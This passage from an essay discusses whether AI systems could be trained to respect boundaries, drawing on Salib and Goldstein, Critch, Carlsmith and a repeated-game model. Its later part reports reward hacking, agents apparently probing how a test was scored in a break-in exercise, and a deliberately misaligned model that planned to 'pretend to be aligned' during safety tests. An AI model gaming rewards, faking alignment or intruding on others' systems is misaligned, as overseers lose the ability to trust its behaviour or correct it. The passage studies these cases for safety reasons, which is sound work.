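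Property could also make AI systems stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give them a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their affairs private. They would also attach duties to the rights they do grant, such as a ban on buying weapons. An AI system with money and permission to trade would have something to lose, so courts could apply graduated penalties to the system itself, with small fines for small breaches and large fines for serious ones. For breaches that increase an AI system's power, though, Salib and Goldstein recommend penalties out of proportion to the immediate harm, since waiting for a second offence could be too dangerous.

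### Restraint without fear

Other writers look for a kind of respect that does not depend on what the weaker side can offer or threaten. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory, which represents an agent's wants as numbers attached to outcomes. His boundaries include a cell's membrane as well as a fence around a yard. He treats them as more basic than preferences, so a neighbour should respect a fence without first asking how much its owner minds a trespass. Two sides with very different goals might agree on where a line runs even if they agree on little else.

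The earlier cases suggest two difficulties. Neighbours often disagree about the line itself, as the lobstermen did off Matinicus, and punishing breaches then makes matters worse. Even a clear line does not explain why a much stronger party would stay behind it.

*Being nicer than Clippy*, by Carlsmith, considers whether boundaries would hold between humans and AI systems. Clippy is an imaginary AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith finds that in the world as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes it, only hard power and ethics make a boundary hold. A very powerful AI system would have all the power and might not be ethical.

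Carlsmith argues that humans do often have the ethics to tolerate groups they could overpower. He imagines a growing sect of friendly, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips. Most people would find this a waste, but a liberal society would leave the sect alone even though it could easily stop it. He thinks humans should treat AI systems with strange goals the same way. Humans may defend themselves against a system that kills or steals, but a system's wish to spend its own resources oddly does not by itself justify force. This goes further than Hume, who would have granted weak creatures only gentle treatment.

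Carlsmith does not claim that AI systems would be nice to humans in return. He cites Yudkowsky's view that such niceness is unique to humans, or at least to creatures that evolved, and says this may be right. He also admits that people have no settled account of when something becomes someone's property, or whether a wild animal has a right to its territory.

Developers might be able to train this kind of restraint into AI systems. Many people already have it, and will return a stranger's wallet even when nobody could punish them for keeping it. In the repeated game, suppose a player suffers an internal penalty g in every round in which he cheats, including the rounds after cooperation has broken down. If g is greater than T − R, which is 2 with the ranchers' figures, cheating is worth less than R to him in every round, provided P is no greater than T. He then does better to cooperate with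 a cooperative neighbour whatever the value of d, so this restraint would survive even a great difference in power. If he suffered the penalty only once and P were greater than R, cheating could still be the better choice over a long enough future.

One objection is that developers may not train the value they intend. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI system that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting balloons along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Something similar may have happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Another system learned to collect shields in a game full of monsters and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. An agent that keeps out of other people's systems during training may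 likewise have learned something that only looks like respect for boundaries.

It is also hard to check what a system has learned. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers, but raters cannot judge work they don't understand. Anthropic built a misaligned version of its model Claude to see whether it would hide its goals during safety tests. In one test, the model's reasoning included a plan to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed.

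The values an AI system serves also have to be those of some particular person or group. Salib and Goldstein note that if two rival groups each had an AI system faithful to that group's interests, the systems would be in conflict too. An AI system that faithfully serves a selfish user may trespass for him, as Ellis's ranch hands did for Ellis.

Even if an AI agent has been trained to have good values, its neighbours cannot see inside it to confirm this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* explains that training an agent to behave well does not assure the people it deals with that a human will be held responsible if a user tells it to break the law.
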